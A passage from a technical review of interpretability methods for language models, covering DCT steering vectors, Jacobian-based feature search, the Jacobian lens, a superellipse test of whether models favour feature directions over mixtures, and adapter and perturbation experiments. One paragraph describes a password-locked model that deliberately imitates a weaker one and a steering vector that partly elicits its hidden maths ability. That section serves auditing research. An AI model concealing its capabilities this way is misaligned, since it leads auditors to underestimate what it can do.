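$T^{(k)}$ is the table of $k$-th derivatives of the model's function $\Delta$, $\hat{T}^{(k)}$ is the same table for the small network, and $R$ is the length of the push. Nobody could calculate all these tables, but nobody has to. The factors $1/k!$ are the ones in the Taylor series, the sum that rebuilds a function from its derivatives. When we expand the squares, the infinite sum turns back into the function itself, and minimising the loss becomes the same as maximising

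$$\sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell\langle u_\ell, \Delta(Rv_\ell)\rangle - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell,\ell'} \alpha_\ell\alpha_{\ell'}\langle u_\ell, u_{\ell'}\rangle\left(e^{\langle v_\ell, v_{\ell'}\rangle} - 1\right).$$

This holds as long as $R$ is small enough for the Taylor series to converge. Computing the first sum only requires running the model with a push of length $R$ along each input direction and measuring how far the later activation moves along the matching output direction. For a single direction, this is essentially the MELBO objective, because the best output direction is the one in which the activation moves. The second sum penalises terms that duplicate one another.

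Mack's algorithm for this version, called orthogonalised gradient iteration, goes as follows:

1. Choose starting directions from a rough version of the Jacobian, which covers only 32 random combinations of the later coordinates.
2. Make the input directions perpendicular.
3. For each input direction, add a push of length $R$, run the model to the target layer, and record the change.
4. Use backpropagation to find the gradient, which is the direction in which to alter $v_\ell$ so that the later activation moves further along the current $u_\ell$.
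5. Replace $u_\ell$ with the recorded change and $v_\ell$ with the gradient, and rescale both to length one.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about ten times, then solve for the strengths $\alpha_\ell$.

Step 5 replaces each direction outright instead of adjusting it slightly, so the algorithm needs only a few rounds. The original MELBO search needed between 100 and 1,000 steps for each vector. The algorithm uses step 2 instead of the penalty to discourage duplicates. No one has proved that the result is correct, even when there is no error term.

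| Gate | What the fit uses | When recovery works in the ideal case | Main cost at 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Jacobian | Features exactly perpendicular | 4,096 backward passes |
| Quadratic | Hessian | Proof for small overlaps | Second-derivative products in every round |
| Exponential | Pushes of length $R$ and their gradients | Plausible for small overlaps, no proof | 5,120 backward passes |

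The last figure is for 512 directions and ten rounds. Computing the full Jacobian takes one backward pass (one run of backpropagation) for each later coordinate, so the exponential version takes only about a quarter more computation than the Jacobian alone. On a model with seven billion parameters, Mack learned 512 vectors from one prompt in about 30 seconds, using a single high-end graphics card.

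The user still has to choose $R$. If it is too small, the slopes dominate and the ambiguity between sums and differences returns. If it is too large, the fit depends on high-order terms that are probably mostly noise. Mack pushes along random directions and increases $R$ until the actual change differs from the Jacobian's prediction by a set amount. The same amount worked for several models of about seven billion parameters. On another model it gave an $R$ too small to have any effect, and Mack had to multiply $R$ by four.

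### Results on new prompts

Mack compared the versions on a chat model with seven billion parameters, using layer 10 as the source and layer 20 as the target. Each version learned 512 directions from 2 to 16 training prompts. Mack used 32 prompts to choose the best direction, then measured how much it changed the model's refusals on 100 new ones. The exponential version generalised best, and its scores stopped improving at about a dozen training prompts. *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025), which compares its own steering method with DCTs, uses the exponential version because it generalises best.

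The exponential version performed best, narrowly ahead of the quadratic version and the rough Jacobian from step 1. Only the full Jacobian did much worse. Mack attributes this to distortion from forcing the directions to be perpendicular, but the rough Jacobian's input directions are perpendicular too, so this can't fully explain the result. Mack recommends trying the rough Jacobian first when looking for one prominent behaviour. However, it can return only 32 distinct directions, and Mack's impression was that it missed many of the more interesting ones.

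In Mack's other tests, which also concerned refusals, hundreds of partly overlapping directions had much the same effect, as with the "write code" vectors. The number of directions a DCT returns therefore does not indicate how many concepts are in the model.

The best evidence that a DCT can reveal something hidden is still the vector that partly unlocked the password-locked DeepSeek-Math-7B. When locked, this model imitated the answers of a much weaker one-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on MATH questions was 3% when locked and 65% with the password. Mack learned 512 vectors from eight questions, without changing any settings, and chose the one that did best on 32 more. With that vector, the locked model answered 23% of 100 test questions correctly, which closed about a third of the gap.

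The gain is far too large to be chance on 100 questions. Finding the 512 vectors required no correct answers, but choosing among them did. An auditor in the same position would have learned that the model had some hidden mathematical ability but would have badly underestimated how much, so a result like this one is only a lower limit on what a model can do.

### An earlier attempt with Jacobians

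In *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues looked for a language model's features in its Jacobians before Mack did. They wanted to remove patterns that are prominent in the activations but don't affect later computation. They discarded directions along which the activations hardly varied and rescaled the others to vary equally. They then rotated the axes to line up with the singular vectors of the Jacobians between neighbouring layers, combined over a whole dataset, and dropped any direction that did not affect the next layer.

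This worked on small networks. In an image classifier, the method isolated a single direction that separated animals from vehicles. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only the variation in the activations, spread this distinction over several directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the animal–vehicle direction to the right value for each picture, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they interpreted the direction correctly.

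In GPT-2 small, the four most important directions encoded a token's position in the text. Most of the other directions examined had no clear meaning. One seemed to represent the first part of surnames and brand names, but it was also active on other text. Overall, the directions were no easier to interpret than those from PCA.

One possible reason is that Bushnaq and colleagues' method assumes there are no more features than dimensions. If a language model stores its features in superposition, no rotation can line the axes up with all of them. The example with two features shows that the singular vectors can be mixtures even when there are enough dimensions. Neighbouring layers may also be too close together for unimportant effects to fade, but this explanation is less likely because Bushnaq and colleagues got similar results with Jacobians from each layer to the last one.

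### The J-lens

Jacobians proved much more informative once researchers chose in advance which later directions to measure. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) measured one such direction for each token in the vocabulary. They used their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to look for the direction at an earlier layer that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text.

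They first average the Jacobian over many contexts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is an activation near the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. The average is over both positions and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data. Averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt also reflects what the model is doing with a concept in that prompt. By default, the lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, stops at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.

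A language model multiplies its final activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, to get a score for each token. The J-lens vectors for layer $\ell$ are the rows of $W_UJ_\ell$, one for each token. To read an activation, Gurnee and colleagues multiply it by $J_\ell$, rescale the result as the model would, multiply by $W_U$, and list the tokens with the highest scores. The older logit lens does the same without $J_\ell$. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* explains that the logit lens therefore assumes that early layers represent things along the same directions as the last layer.

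The example with two features shows why it helps to fix the outputs. Suppose the two later coordinates were the scores of two words. The J-lens vectors would be the rows of the Jacobian, $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, which are the features that the singular vectors mixed together. This works because each feature affects only one word. If several features make the same word more likely, that word's J-lens vector is a weighted sum of them. The vector for "bank", for instance, presumably combines a feature about money with one about rivers.

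The J-lens still needs a corpus, but a much smaller one than an SAE does. The default corpus has 128,000 tokens, compared with 400 million for the SAEs in the Qwen experiment, and even ten sequences were enough to outperform the logit lens. Every token in the vocabulary gets a vector, even if it never occurs in the corpus, so the lens does not leave out a concept just because it is rare, as long as a single token names it.

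### What the J-lens found

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. At intermediate layers, the J-lens lists "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses this concept, they measured how much of the activation lay along the vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts, and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

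They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Swapping the concept in that step for another of the same kind produced the answer that matched the new concept in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts worked at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, so the swaps probably worked because the model used the concept to work out the answer, not just because the vector for "ant" contained some of the vector for "6".

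Replacing "France" with "China" also worked across different questions, changing the model's answers to China's capital, language and continent. Such exchanges succeeded in 76 of 192 trials across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. In the failed cases, the original concept often had only a weak J-lens reading, so the model may have represented it in some other way.

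J-lens vectors account for only a small part of the activations. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied each concept. They split each vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part contained only about 10–15% of the variance, but exchanging it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 prompts. Exchanging the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the J-lens part from changing in response. A method that tries to explain as much variance as possible would therefore mostly capture the remainder. These exchanges do not test whether the model favours J-lens directions over mixtures of them.

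The effect of a J-lens vector depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" vector for the "French" one. When asked to name an author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must also have represented the language in another way, and a researcher who tested only the continuation would have concluded that the "Spanish" vector did nothing.

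The lens also can't show a whole word that spans several tokens, so "photosynthesis" can appear only as a fragment such as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues partly solved this with a different kind of vector, made by averaging activations from passages that lead up to a chosen word. These vectors handled longer words about as well as short ones, but they sometimes picked up the model's final answer instead of the intermediate step. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readings are mostly noise, either because those layers contain nothing the model could put into words or because an average Jacobian is too crude to find it.

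Gurnee and colleagues also compare the J-lens representations to a global workspace, which in one theory of the brain makes information available for reasoning and report. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, distinguishes the lens technique from the space its vectors define. This distinction is useful because the exchanges are evidence for the technique whether or not the comparison with the brain is accurate.

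Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. In invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, Neel Nanda reports reproducing some of the findings on a model with public weights, but the attempt on GPT-2 failed. GPT-2 is much smaller than the Claude models, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know how small a model can be and still have such representations.

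## Does the model favour concept directions over mixtures of them?

Both a single concept and a mixture such as "cat plus car" can produce a strong response. But if the model has separate features for cats and cars, it might respond more readily to either one than to a mixture of them. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested for this preference in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, published in June 2026. Hänni and colleagues' theory predicts that a model computing in superposition must suppress interference while letting through changes along true feature directions, which is the error correction the title refers to.

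### Pushing along two directions at once

The test uses pairs of directions, such as wealth and gender. As before, the researchers make each direction perpendicular to the anchor prompt's activation $\mathbf{a}$, and they also make the two perpendicular to each other. This gives unit vectors $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$, and a mixing angle $\varphi$ describes every blend of them:

$$\mathbf{u}(\varphi) = \cos\varphi\,\mathbf{u}_1 + \sin\varphi\,\mathbf{u}_2.$$

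The blend is pure wealth at 0°, pure gender at 90°, and an equal mix of the two at 45°. For each blend, the researchers turn the activation toward $\mathbf{u}(\varphi)$ and record the angle $\alpha$ at which the plateau ends, which is where the later layers' response first exceeds the threshold.

How this angle should vary with the blend depends on how the model combines the two parts of a push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim assume that the response depends on the sum

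$$S = \sum_i w_i\,\lvert\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}\rvert^p,$$

where $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the change in the activation, the $\mathbf{f}_i$ are the model's feature directions, and the weight $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to each one. The response can be any increasing function of $S$, so the test works equally well whether it rises steadily or jumps.

Suppose $\mathbf{u}_1$ and $\mathbf{u}_2$ are two of the features, and the push hardly affects the others. Turning the activation by $\alpha$ moves it by $\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\sin\alpha\cos\varphi$ along the first and by $\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\sin\alpha\sin\varphi$ along the second. (The turn also shortens the original activation, but that change is perpendicular to both directions and drops out.) The plateau ends when $S$ reaches some fixed level. If the pure directions end it at the angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, dividing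 by that level removes the unknown weights and leaves

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

Each fraction is the part of the push along one direction divided by the push needed along that direction alone. If the two fractions are $x$ and $y$, the curve is a superellipse, $x^p + y^p = 1$. It is a circle at $p = 2$ and bulges toward the corners of a square as $p$ grows. The researchers fit $p$ to the measured points, typically 33 per pair.

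Dividing by $\sin\alpha_1$ and $\sin\alpha_2$ removes any advantage a direction has because the model is more sensitive to it. The exponent then depends only on how the pure directions compare with their blends. A third feature that overlaps with both directions could still distort the curve, so an average over many pairs is more informative than the exponent from a single pair.

### How large is the preference?

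For an even mixture in the normalised coordinates, $x$ and $y$ both equal $2^{-1/p}$. The distance from the centre is therefore

$$\sqrt{2}\cdot 2^{-1/p} = 2^{1/2 - 1/p}.$$

The distance one must push along the mixture, divided by the distance along either direction alone, is 1 at $p = 2$, so the mixture has no disadvantage there. This ratio is about 1.06 at $p = 2.42$, the average for contrastive directions, and approaches 1.41 as $p$ grows without limit.

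For example, if the wealth and gender directions each ended the plateau at 20°, an even mixture of them would end it at 20° with an exponent of 2 and at about 21.3° with an exponent of 2.42. If the model had a completely independent threshold for each concept, the mixture would end the plateau at about 29°.

At $p = 2.42$, each half of the mixture needs to be only 75% as large as it would have to be alone to end the plateau. The figure would be 71% if the model had no preference for concept directions ($p = 2$), and 100% if each concept had an independent threshold. The two concepts' effects therefore combine substantially, and the model is much closer to having no preference than to having independent thresholds.

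### Why an exponent of 2 can't favour enough directions

A small departure from 2 is interesting because $p = 2$ is incompatible with favouring more directions than the space has dimensions. At that exponent, the sum becomes a quadratic form:

$$S = \sum_i w_i(\mathbf{f}_i\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta})^2 = \boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}A\,\boldsymbol{\delta}, \qquad A = \sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{f}_i\mathbf{f}_i^{\top}.$$

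$A$ is a $d \times d$ matrix for a model with $d$ dimensions, no matter how many features go into the sum. It has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues, its eigenvectors are perpendicular, and the sensitivity along any other direction is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues are all equal, every direction is equally sensitive. Otherwise, tilting a push toward the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue always increases the response, so only that direction can be more sensitive than all its neighbours. But Heimersheim's programme assumes that every feature direction is more sensitive than its neighbours.

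The three arrows for French, poetry and sport share two dimensions, at 120° to one another. A push of length 1 along French has projections of 1, −½ and −½ onto the arrows, whose squares add up to 1.5. A push of the same length at right angles to French has projections of 0, about 0.87 and about −0.87, whose squares also add up to 1.5. The total is the same for every other direction in those two dimensions, so a model with equal weights and an exponent of 2 could not favour French over any mixture.

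At $p = 6$, the totals are 1.03 along French and 0.84 at right angles to it, so the model is more sensitive along the arrow than along the mixture. But at $p = 3$ they are 1.25 and 1.30, so it is slightly less sensitive along the arrow. An exponent above 2 makes it possible to favour more directions than there are dimensions, but does not guarantee it. In thousands of dimensions, the overlaps between features are much smaller than in this example, so a lower exponent can be enough.

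The test can show that the model responds less readily to a mixture than to the directions that make it up, once we allow for their individual sensitivities. An exponent above 2 does not mean that every feature is more sensitive than every mixture. At $p = 2.42$, a mixture of two equally sensitive features needs a push 6% longer than either of them does, so it is still more sensitive than a third feature that needs a push 10% longer than they do. Directions in Gemma differ in sensitivity by far more than that.

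### The exponents in Gemma-2-9B

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 33 contrastive directions. Ten represented natural languages, nine programming languages, and the rest contrasts such as honesty, refusal, age and verb tense. Of the 528 possible pairs, they kept the 318 with a cosine similarity below 0.1. Making two directions perpendicular hardly changes them when they overlap this little, but it can badly distort them when they overlap more.

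They also tested pairs of MELBO directions and pairs of SAE latents. From a dictionary of about 16,000 latents, they chose the 33 that were most active on 10,000 short web texts.

The researchers used three kinds of control: uniformly random directions, the top PCA directions (along which the activations vary most), and random differences. Random differences were the most demanding control. They are made like contrastive directions, but from randomly paired texts, so they share the typical variation of real activations and lack only a consistent difference in meaning.

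The last column of the table gives the extra push that an even mixture needs at the mean exponent.

| Directions | Mean $p$ | 95% interval | Median $p$ | Extra push for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 | 6% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 | 4% |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 | 3% |
| PCA | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 | 0.5% |
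| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 | 0.8% |

Each direction appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The researchers allowed for this by resampling directions instead of pairs when they calculated the intervals. The interval for contrastive directions is clearly above those of all three controls. The interval for SAE latents is also above them, though only just above the one for PCA. The evidence for MELBO is weaker, because its interval starts at 2.01 and overlaps with those of all three controls.

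The curves fit well, with a typical distance of less than 2% between the measured points and the fitted curve in every set of conditions. Because the bulge itself is only 3–6%, an error of this size makes the exponent of a single pair uncertain, but it matters much less for an average over hundreds of pairs.

These results count against a purely quadratic response, but they are only indirect evidence for superposition. Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so 33 directions would fit without superposition. A model with only as many features as dimensions could also have an exponent above 2 if it applied a separate threshold to each feature. The experiment supports the kind of response that superposition requires, but it does not show that the model favours more directions than it has dimensions.

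### Does the result hold up?

If the preference depends on the direction, it should weaken as the direction is rotated. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated the directions from 40 of the contrastive pairs toward random ones, using four sets of random targets. The median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. This confirms that the exponent depends on something specific to contrastive directions. It does not show that they are the best possible directions, because in a space this large a random rotation will almost never lead toward a nearby direction with an even higher exponent.

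The result for contrastive directions also held when the researchers

- pushed at layers 5, 10 and 20 instead of layer 2, or at a different token position;
- measured the response at layers 30 and 35 instead of layer 40;
- used cosine distance or KL divergence to measure it;
- halved or doubled the threshold;
- added a vector instead of rotating the activation;
- took the anchor prompts from English Wikipedia, Chinese Wikipedia or computer code.

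The researchers also repeated the test on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across all these variations. The agreement between measures is reassuring because KL divergence and distance give response curves of different shapes. There is much less evidence for the SAE result, since they tested latents only in Gemma and from a single dictionary.

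No other group seems to have repeated the test, although the code is public. The researchers described the work on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, and a month later the forum's topic page on computation in superposition, *Comp-In-Sup*, listed the post with no comments. The closest independent evidence is from Finlayson and colleagues, who found that activations pass from one basin to another along steering directions for particular features. This also suggests that the model treats such directions specially, but the measurement differs from the comparison with mixtures.

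### A toy network with known features

Nobody knows Gemma's true features, so the researchers also tried the test on an artificial network with known features. It follows a design by Dmitry Vaintrob and has 1,024 neurons for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. Each input has one value per feature, with two set to 1 and the rest to 0, and random noise is added to every value. The network's task is to remove the noise.

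It does so by multiplying the input by a random matrix of 0s, 1s and −1s, applying $\tanh^3$ to each neuron, and multiplying the result by the matrix's transpose. Cubing turns 0.1 into 0.001 but leaves 1 unchanged, so weak signals shrink relative to strong ones. The researchers only chose how many of the matrix's entries should be zero and adjusted the overall scale of the input and output, without training the matrix.

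They then left two features switched on and pushed along pairs of the others. In a network with 8,192 features, the plateau ended at a length of 4.1 to 4.3 along a single feature, 4.7 along an even mixture of two features, and 5.9 along a random direction. Across the three network sizes, the exponents for true features were between 3 and 3.4, and were highest when the most features shared each neuron. As the researchers rotated the directions away from the true features, the exponent fell steadily toward 2.

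The toy network therefore confirms that the test can detect error correction where it exists. It may also explain why the exponents in language models are low. When the tested directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the toy network's true features, the exponent fell to between 2.3 and 2.6, close to what contrastive directions gave in Gemma. If contrastive directions are about this far from Gemma's own features, the exponent for those features could be 3 or more.

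This is possible, but it is also possible that contrastive directions are accurate and the model favours its features only slightly. No measurement in Gemma distinguishes between the two explanations. The researchers attach little importance to the exact numbers, because the toy network has only two layers, an unusual activation function and features that are either on or off.

It is also unclear whether ordinary training produces such a correction. Ferreira da Silva later described a small network that did learn to compute in superposition, with 50 neurons for 100 functions. It limits interference more crudely, by making its active features weaker than they should be, which reduces how much they leak into the inactive ones. The network has only one hidden layer, so we can't tell from it whether a deeper network would learn to remove interference after each step.

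### Why did SAE latents look random in the earlier test?

Three months earlier, the same researchers had found that Gemma responded to SAE latents and random directions in nearly the same way. They took this as evidence against the view that SAEs find the features a model computes with. The new exponent of 2.28 for SAE latents suggests that they are among the directions the model favours.

The results are compatible because the earlier test measured how far the researchers had to push along a latent before the plateau ended, while the exponent measures whether a mixture of two latents needs a longer push than either latent alone. Suppose two latents each end the plateau at 60°, and so do two random directions. The earlier test would show no difference between the latents and the random directions. But if the latents have an exponent of 2.28, an even mixture of them ends the plateau at about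 65°, while a mixture of the random directions still ends it at 60°.

The choice of latents may matter too. The earlier test used latents that were active on the prompt or picked at random, but the researchers measured the exponent for the 33 latents most active across 10,000 texts, about 0.2% of the dictionary. SAEs recover common directions much better than rare ones, at least in artificial data, so these 33 may well be more accurate than typical latents, for which nobody has measured the exponent.

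The type of dictionary may matter as well, since Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2 that latents from sparser dictionaries had more effect.

Low sensitivity doesn't rule out that the model favours a direction, so the earlier conclusion about SAEs was too strong. But the new result covers too few latents to show that the model favours the dictionary's directions in general.

### A mixture can pass the test

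A high exponent for a pair does not show that each of its directions is a single concept. Take four perpendicular features to which the model is equally sensitive, cat, car, dog and boat, and pair "cat plus car" with "dog plus boat". A push of $x$ along the former and $y$ along the latter moves cat and car by $x/\sqrt{2}$ each, and dog and boat by $y/\sqrt{2}$ each. With equal weights of 1, the sum is

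$$S = 2\left(\frac{x}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^p + 2\left(\frac{y}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^p = 2^{1 - p/2}\,(x^p + y^p).$$

This is the sum for two pure features multiplied by a constant, which the normalisation removes. The two mixtures would therefore get exactly the same exponent as "cat" and "dog".

A mixture is detectable only when the other direction in the pair involves the same features. For example, an even blend of "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" is pure cat, which ends the plateau sooner than either of them, so this pair would have an exponent below 2. Random directions have an exponent of about 2 because each involves almost every feature, so any two share most of their features. A high exponent therefore shows that two directions each concentrate on a limited set of features and share few of them, but each set can contain more than one feature.

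This affects the coloured shapes, for which an SAE tends to learn latents for whole objects although the model represents colour and shape separately. The latents for "blue square" and "red circle" have no property in common, so they would pass the test as easily as "blue" and "square" would. Comparing "blue square" with "red square", which share a property, might reveal the mistake, but their cosine similarity is 0.5 and the researchers' limit of 0.1 would exclude them. The exponent of 2.28 for SAE latents is therefore good evidence that they are not arbitrary directions, but it doesn't show whether they separate concepts as the model does.

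A search that directly raises the exponent would be valuable because measuring the exponent requires no labels. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this in preliminary experiments, but the directions they found had high exponents without otherwise behaving like features. They concluded that an exponent above 2 is probably necessary for a direction to be a feature, but not sufficient.

They have not published the details, but the calculation above suggests one possible reason. A search can raise the exponent by finding mixtures with nothing in common. Another possible reason is that the exponent ignores sensitivity, so a search may settle on directions that hardly affect the model. The toy network would be a good place to investigate, because one could check whether the search finds the features the researchers built into it. For now, the exponent is useful for checking candidates from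 other methods.

### Testing the J-lens

At Neel Nanda's suggestion, the researchers then applied the test to J-lens vectors, which represent the words a model is disposed to output. Ferreira da Silva reports that they used Qwen3.6-27B, a 64-layer model, and pushed at layer 36, where the J-lens is informative and many layers remain for the push to act on. They selected 100 pairs of vectors with little overlap, using 200 different words from a set of 1,200 single-token Chinese words.

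The model did not favour J-lens vectors over mixtures of them, but it did favour contrastive directions over their mixtures, so the test had not stopped working on a larger model.

English words were harder to test because their J-lens vectors overlapped more. Only one pair had a cosine similarity below 0.1, so the researchers had to raise the limit to 0.25. They do not know why English and Chinese differ in this way.

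The result lowered the researchers' trust in both the J-lens and their own test. If the test is valid, J-lens vectors do not line up with the model's features. But the test might be wrong, because there is also good evidence for the J-lens, including a replication of the core findings on the same model, reported in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*.

Both could also be right, because swapping two J-lens vectors can change a model's answer even if each vector is a blend of many features, as long as the blends contain the relevant ones. The blends for different words may share many features, which is consistent with the large overlaps among English words. The small overlaps among the chosen Chinese words do not contradict this, because perpendicular vectors can still involve the same features, as "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" do.

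How the lens finds its vectors may also matter. Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, shows that the lens favours directions along which small perturbations grow from layer to layer and have a consistent effect across token positions and contexts. Ostrow checked this theory on a toy transformer and on a mathematically ideal predictor for the same simple task.

Growth of this kind does not require any preference over mixtures. If a push $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ has a purely linear effect $J\boldsymbol{\delta}$, the squared size of the response is

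$$\lVert J\boldsymbol{\delta}\rVert^2 = \boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}J^{\top}J\,\boldsymbol{\delta},$$

which is a quadratic form, with an exponent of exactly 2. The lens therefore selects directions by a property that gives no reason to expect a higher exponent. This explanation is tentative, because Ostrow's theory concerns small pushes, while the test depends on pushes large enough to end the plateau.

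A further test would be to build a contrastive direction for each of the same 200 words and measure its exponent at the same layer. If those exponents were well above 2, the problem would probably lie in how the lens constructs its vectors. If they were also about 2, the model may not favour the directions for individual words, however one finds them.

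## What does changing weights show that changing activations does not?

When a researcher adds a steering vector at some layer, the model usually receives the same push at every token position. A changed weight has an effect that depends on what the model is processing there. Take an MLP layer whose output weights $W$ turn the neuron values $\mathbf{m}_t$ at position $t$ into a vector for the residual stream. Adding a vector $\mathbf{v}$ gives

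$$W\mathbf{m}_t + \mathbf{v},$$

while adding the simplest kind of matrix, $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{a}^\top$, to the weights gives

$$(W + \mathbf{u}\mathbf{a}^{\top})\,\mathbf{m}_t = W\mathbf{m}_t + (\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{m}_t)\,\mathbf{u}.$$

The weight change always pushes along $\mathbf{u}$, but the size of the push is $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{m}_t$. If $\mathbf{a}$ picks out a neuron that is active only on digits, the weight change pushes the model only on digits. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that a steering vector amounts to a change in a layer's bias, the constant it adds to its output. Steering is therefore a special case of changing parameters, one that has the same effect on every input.

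Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, analyzed how closely weight changes and activation changes can reproduce each other's effects in the gated MLP layers of models such as Llama and Gemma. For small changes, altering the weights applied to the layer's input has much the same form as altering the input. But changing the output weights adds a term that a change in the input generally can't reproduce. Changing an MLP layer's weights also doesn't affect the part of the residual stream that bypasses the layer, while a linear change to the activation after the layer affects both that part and the layer's output. When Adila and colleagues trained both kinds of change for various tasks, the combination performed up to 3.8% better than either alone.

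### Adapters learned without labels

In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, Mack also searched for weight changes that reveal behaviours nobody has labelled. Mack suspected that some behaviours need different pushes at different positions, and that the neuron values might already contain the information needed to choose them. The search used a low-rank adapter, which is a sum of a few matrices like $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{a}^\top$:

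$$W' = W + R\,BA^{\top}.$$

The columns of $A$ and $B$ have length 1, so $R$ sets the size of the change. As with MELBO vectors, the objective was to move the later activations as far as possible.

Mack learned adapters for Qwen-1.8B from an arithmetic problem with no solved example. One adapter made the model explain its answer in Portuguese, and it did so on other problems too. The arithmetic was wrong each time:

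| Problem | Correct $a \times b$ | Answer with the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| $a = 8+2,\ b = 9+1$ (used for the search) | 100 | 17 |
| $a = 1+2,\ b = 5+3$ | 24 | −24 |
| $a = 3+3,\ b = 9+1$ | 60 | 12 |
| $a = 2+8,\ b = 8+3$ | 110 | 10 |

In the first problem, the model explained that $a \times b$ means adding 8 and 9. In the second, it used the formula $(a+b)(a-b)$. Mack calls the adapter "Portuguese math-reasoning", but only the Portuguese generalised reliably. The MELBO vector for step-by-step arithmetic did improve accuracy on other problems, though it came from a different prompt. Mack had the impression that adapters generalise less coherently than vectors, and attributes this to the adapters' greater freedom.

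Counting the adjustable numbers supports this explanation. On a 20-token prompt, a single matrix $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{a}^\top$ produces 20 pushes of different sizes, and $\mathbf{a}$ has thousands of entries, one for each neuron in the layer. Some choice of $\mathbf{a}$ can therefore produce any pattern of sizes within the limit set by $R$, unless the neuron values at some positions are linear combinations of those at others. Because the search can tailor the pushes to this one prompt, its result is weak evidence of what the adapter will do on another.

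Training the adapter on several prompts would leave it less freedom. Mack also suggests making it act at only a few positions. This would make it easier to interpret, because an adapter can push activations in a different direction at each position and so may not correspond to any single feature.

### Fine-tuning on one altered example

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, change weights for a different purpose. They reason that if a model uses the same representation for two sentences, then training it on one should also change how it handles the other. For example, they train a model to put the nonsense word "glam" in place of "duck" in "A duck quacks", using the loss

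$$\mathcal{L} = \log p(\text{duck} \mid \text{context}) - \log p(\text{glam} \mid \text{context}).$$

They let every weight change but take only one to five training steps. Then they test the altered model $\tilde p$ on another sentence, such as "The duck led her ducklings", and compare it with the original model $p$:

$$\mathcal{R} = \ln\frac{\tilde p(\text{glam})}{\tilde p(\text{duck})} - \ln\frac{p(\text{glam})}{p(\text{duck})}.$$

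Suppose the probability of "duck" falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the probability of "glam" rises from 0.001 to 0.01. The ratio of "glam" to "duck" increases 20-fold, so $\mathcal{R}$ is about 3. If this ratio changes much less in a sentence about eating duck, the model presumably represents the animal and the food somewhat separately.

Rozner and Shain repeat this for every pair of sentences in a set. They summarise the results with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a pair from the same class shows more transfer than a pair from different classes. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

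One test used 98 sentences with words ending in "-er", which can mark a person who does something ("teacher") or a comparison ("taller"). The training example removed the ending. Another test used 20 nouns with two to five meanings each. Both tests used models that fill in a missing word from the text on either side.

| Model | "-er", trained | "-er", untrained | Word meanings, trained | Word meanings, untrained |
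|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

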